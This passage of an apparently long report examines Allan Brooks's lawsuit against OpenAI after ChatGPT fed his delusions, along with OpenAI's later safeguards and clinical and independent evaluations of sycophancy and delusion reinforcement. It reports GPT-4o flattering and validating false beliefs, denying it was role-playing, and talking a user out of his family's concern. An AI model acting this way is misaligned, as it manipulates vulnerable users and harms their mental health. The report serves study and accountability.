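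Clinical records are better suited to questions about medical history. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. But such a review would miss someone like Brooks unless he sought psychiatric care, and it would also miss patients who never mentioned a chatbot to their doctor.

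### Brooks v. OpenAI

Brooks's complaint is dated 6 November 2025. His suit was one of seven that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed against OpenAI that month, and it began in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The defendants are three OpenAI companies and Altman personally.

Brooks makes five claims. The first two rest on strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. He alleges that GPT-4o's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of dangers it knew or could have known about. The third and fourth repeat these allegations as negligence claims, which depend on whether OpenAI was careless. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law and includes an allegation that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence through ChatGPT.

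A design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. They object to features they say OpenAI built to maximise engagement, and to the lack of an automatic way to end dangerous conversations. They add that OpenAI already had safer designs in other areas, such as copyright.

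Brooks's lawyers also blame the launch of GPT-4o in spring 2024, alleging that Altman cut months of safety testing. Milton reports that OpenAI squeezed the testing into a week to launch a day ahead of a Google release, and that the company later denied cutting corners. This seems the weaker part of Brooks's case, because he went on using ChatGPT for another year without incident. The memory feature and the spring 2025 updates, which his lawyers also cite, came much closer to his three-week episode.

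Some passages in the complaint call Brooks "Allan Madden" and refer to the loss of "her job and apartment". These passages seem to come from the suit of another plaintiff, Hannah Madden, and are not reliable even as a statement of what Brooks alleges.

Brooks wants damages, his subscription fees back and a court order that would change how OpenAI runs ChatGPT. The company would have to:

- redesign it to make psychological dependency less likely, and warn users of that risk
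- alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs
- prevent false and misleading advice
- stop marketing it as a productivity tool without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor and publish its internal safety testing every year

He also asks for the deletion of models and training data built from conversations that OpenAI obtained without appropriate safeguards.

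The audits and disclosures are the most practical of these demands. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never gives false advice. The emergency alerts would require software that can tell a delusion from an odd idea. Even if that software wrongly flagged only one in every thousand of 700 million weekly users, it would send 700,000 mistaken alerts.

OpenAI's terms are another obstacle because they require arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Brooks's lawyers argue that such terms are unconscionable.

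The case is now part of a coordinated California proceeding, JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven others on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and the plaintiffs in two of the other cases opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was in place, which may be why OpenAI had filed no defence when Milton's article appeared in March. He made no finding on whether Brooks's allegations are true.

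The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs are applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the courts accept this argument, Brooks could lose his two strict liability claims, though his negligence claims might survive.

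The litigation has grown considerably since Brooks filed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on 14 October, that Tech Justice Law expected to join the proceeding. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. Brooks makes much the same argument, but rulings in those states would not decide his case.

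By 1 December 2026, the California proceeding included 33 suits and was now before Judge Ethan Schulman. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published that day, treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

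## What OpenAI said about the case and changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI has commented briefly to the press on Brooks's case at least three times. Before the New York Times published its reconstruction, the reporters sent the company parts of the transcript. According to the article as DT Next ran it, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right" and was improving the model's behaviour with help from mental health experts. Role play is an odd description of what happened, because Brooks had asked ChatGPT on 13 May whether it was playing a role and it had said no.

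In October 2025 Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings. A spokesperson said that the conversations "were with an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. That was true, since GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August. But a newer model does not fix the support team's handling of Brooks's reports, which Adler had also criticised.

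*Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* (Mach, 2025) reported that when Brooks sued in November, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said the company was reviewing the filings. The statement could have applied to any of the seven suits filed that day. OpenAI did not explain in any of these replies why ChatGPT had kept agreeing with Brooks, or accept responsibility for it, and the support agent's email is still the closest thing to an admission.

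OpenAI's emphasis changed from role play in August to distress in October and November. Most of its new safeguards also look for distress, so they only partly fit the case of Brooks, who was excited for much of May.

### Break reminders

OpenAI announced its first changes on 4 August 2025, four days before the New York Times article about Brooks appeared. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but named no user. OpenAI may have known by then that the article was coming, but it had other reasons to act. Rolling Stone and the Wall Street Journal had covered other delusions involving ChatGPT in June and July, and Altman had been receiving strange emails from users since March. Brooks's case may have added to the pressure, but the public record does not show that it alone caused the changes.

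The idea for one of the changes, break reminders, predated Brooks's conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers got it from their study with MIT, published in March 2025. The heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so the researchers suggested nudging users to pause during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't pursue the idea until reports of serious harm came in. The colleagues had a point, because unhappiness may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. But a reminder has almost no downside, so weak evidence should have been enough to try one.

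During a long session, ChatGPT shows the reminder, a small pop-up asking whether this is a good time for a break. The user can press "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long a session has to be. The reminder depends only on session length, so a programmer finishing a project gets the same message as someone who, like Brooks, is writing to the National Security Agency.

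Brooks, who used ChatGPT for more than 14 hours a day, would almost certainly have seen the pop-up, but he might not have stopped. When his brother told him that he seemed manic, he took the remark back to ChatGPT, which talked him out of the concern, and a pop-up is easier to dismiss than a brother's warning. Vasan, the psychiatrist who read his transcript, wanted companies to go further by interrupting very long conversations, suggesting sleep and reminding the user that the chatbot is not a superhuman intelligence.

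### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. After the April rollback, it had tried to make GPT-4o less sycophantic partly through the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that this has less effect than training. For GPT-5, it scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward signal to discourage flattery, which thumbs-up ratings had encouraged.

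On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. GPT-5's reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

These improvements are large, but they are averages over ordinary use. Testing with a fixed set of messages cannot show whether mild praise on the first day grows into something worse by the tenth. OpenAI had also trained the model to do well on this kind of measure, so a good score was unsurprising. When it released GPT-5, the company was still working on reliable tests for emotional dependency and mental distress.

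Some users hated the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The same preference for a warmer chatbot had helped the April update do well in its user test. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. He told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

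GPT-4o remained in use in ChatGPT into the autumn of 2025. By 31 August 2026, it was no longer in ChatGPT. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, noted on that date that only developers could still use it, through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

### Detecting distress and switching models

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) described the company's safeguards for people in crisis and where they fell short. Classifiers meant to block certain dangerous replies sometimes underestimated how serious those replies were. Safety training could also become less effective as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

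Another of OpenAI's examples is much closer to Brooks's case. A user who has not slept for two nights says enthusiastically that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might fail to recognize the danger or treat the message as playful, and it could reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would bring such a user back to reality and recommend rest.

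Brooks was also thrilled and barely sleeping. For much of May, a program looking for sadness, fear or talk of self-harm would have had little to detect, because he was asking about mathematics. It would have been more likely to detect his distress after 17 May, once he was frightened of surveillance, but by then he had already contacted the authorities.

OpenAI's next safeguard depends on the same kind of detection. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Its tests indicated that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late September it was testing this routing, and users of GPT-4o were objecting. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Turley said the system may switch to a reasoning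 model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for the purpose, when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. He said that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

Routing by message catches a sudden crisis more easily than a delusional spiral, because most messages in a spiral are harmless on their own. A request to fix a coding error looks the same whether the code is for a school project or for breaking the world's encryption. Even when the system does switch, the new model has to continue a conversation already full of the old model's praise. In the New York Times's test, Claude and Gemini had to continue such a conversation, and both went along with the delusion.

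### What the clinicians found

OpenAI released the promised update to GPT-5 on 3 October and published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, while others rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in these conversations, and used them to train and evaluate the model.

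In OpenAI's sample exchange, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that, and suggests ways to calm down and people to talk to. That reply is far better than any Brooks received before 24 May, but the case is easier than his because a model can reject the claim about aircraft without checking any mathematics.

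Clinicians compared 677 responses to conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Across the three areas they assessed (mental health, suicide and emotional reliance), the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Random guessing between two equally likely answers would produce 50% agreement.

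An automated test gave much better results. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the October model followed OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time and the August model only 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says this test covers isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, so it is relevant to cases like Brooks's. OpenAI created the test after releasing GPT-5 and then tested the August model on it. The 27% score shows that GPT-5 had not solved the problem at launch, even though it was less sycophantic.

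OpenAI deliberately built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, which lowers the older model's score and makes the improvement look bigger. The older score therefore does not mean that GPT-5 mishandled 73% of such conversations in real life.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. Failures in the automated test fell by about 90% between August and October. The clinicians found a drop of 39%, although they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had said in August was worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. That comparison might have been expected to show an even bigger drop. Differences in the cases and graders may explain the gap. But the automated test measured agreement with the guidelines OpenAI had trained the model to follow, while the clinicians also used their own judgement, so their figure is probably the better guide to how much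 had changed.

Neither figure is good evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in a conversation that lasts three weeks. OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but that test concerned suicide and self-harm. Vasan's laboratory at Stanford tested GPT-5 that October with the non-profit Common Sense Media. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long exchange. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards for long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

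### One message in ten thousand

OpenAI estimated in the same post that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that the first figure represents about 560,000 people. It does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any large population includes people with psychosis or mania, and many of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

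Detection is so difficult because the second figure is so low. Suppose that 100 out of a million messages show signs, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector's two rates are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system. It would flag 90 real cases and 9,999 other messages, so less than 1% of its 10,089 flags would be right.

For even half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless messages. In a footnote, OpenAI compared the task to screening for a rare disease and accepted that catching a useful share of cases means tolerating false alarms.

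The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does after flagging a message. If it passes the message to a more careful model, a false alarm means the user gets a slower or stiffer reply. If it alerts a relative, as Brooks's lawsuit demands in some cases, about 111 families would get a false alarm for every correct one. Looking at the whole conversation should help, because two weeks of daily messages about secret discoveries and government surveillance stand out more than any single message.

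### Safeguards added in 2026

OpenAI moved in that direction in May 2026, but for other dangers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model may write when a conversation contains signs of a serious risk. The system keeps each note only for a limited time, and ChatGPT can consult it in a later conversation if it becomes relevant. ChatGPT may then respond more cautiously to a request that looks innocent by itself.

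In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the summaries increased safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those of harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

ChatGPT's ordinary memory may have carried Brooks's theory from one chat into the next, and a safety summary could have carried a warning with it. But the system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user who believes he has broken encryption would not trigger it. OpenAI mentioned biology and cyber safety as possible extensions, but not delusions.

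OpenAI has also improved its testing. Its older tests mostly scored a single reply to a fixed conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes newer tests that use a simulated user who reacts to whatever the model writes, and that score every reply. On these tests, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance but significantly worse on self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed specialists and released in September. Other developers can use the benchmark, which covers everyday worries as well as emergencies.

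Brooks had wanted a person at OpenAI to look at his conversation. In August 2025 the company described one route to human review, for users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. A small team read those conversations and could ban the user or report an imminent threat to the police. By November OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who could not keep up with millions of messages.

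Other people read users' chats to help improve OpenAI's models, not to help the users. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that workers doing this were reading real prompts, some of them very personal.

### Independent tests of newer models

Outside researchers agree that newer models are much less likely to feed a delusion. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 AI model versions and invented users in crisis. GPT-4o and two models of the same period from other companies reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%, depending on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic.

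Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the models that developers use without the apps. The apps were not generally safer, except that they showed banners pointing to crisis resources. If that holds for ChatGPT, most of the improvement has come from training the models, and app safeguards such as safety routing have added little.

Simulated users may be easier to handle than real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 of the 19 users in the earlier study of chat logs, cut into stretches of up to 20 messages. Each model received the conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. The table gives the share of replies with behaviours in two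 of the categories.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 showed less than a third as much delusional behaviour as GPT-4o, but was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo. When GPT-5.4 had more time to reason, delusional behaviour fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. This is a reason to doubt that safety routing helps merely because the second model reasons for longer.

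A model that has stopped endorsing delusions can still agree with users in milder ways. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). One of their research assistants noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. Brooks readily found encouragement in hedged answers, such as Gemini's first reply.

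*DelusionEval* uses transcript excerpts chosen to include harmful replies, which inflates the percentage for the original transcripts. The sample of eighteen people is small, and Brooks helped find participants for the study that supplied the transcripts. OpenAI partly funded the work, though the results are unfavorable to the company.

The test may also make current models look safer than they are in use, because it leaves out ChatGPT's memory and most of each conversation. When Moore and colleagues included more of the earlier messages, GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour increased by about four percentage points for every hundred messages, though that trend may not hold for a conversation as long as Brooks's.
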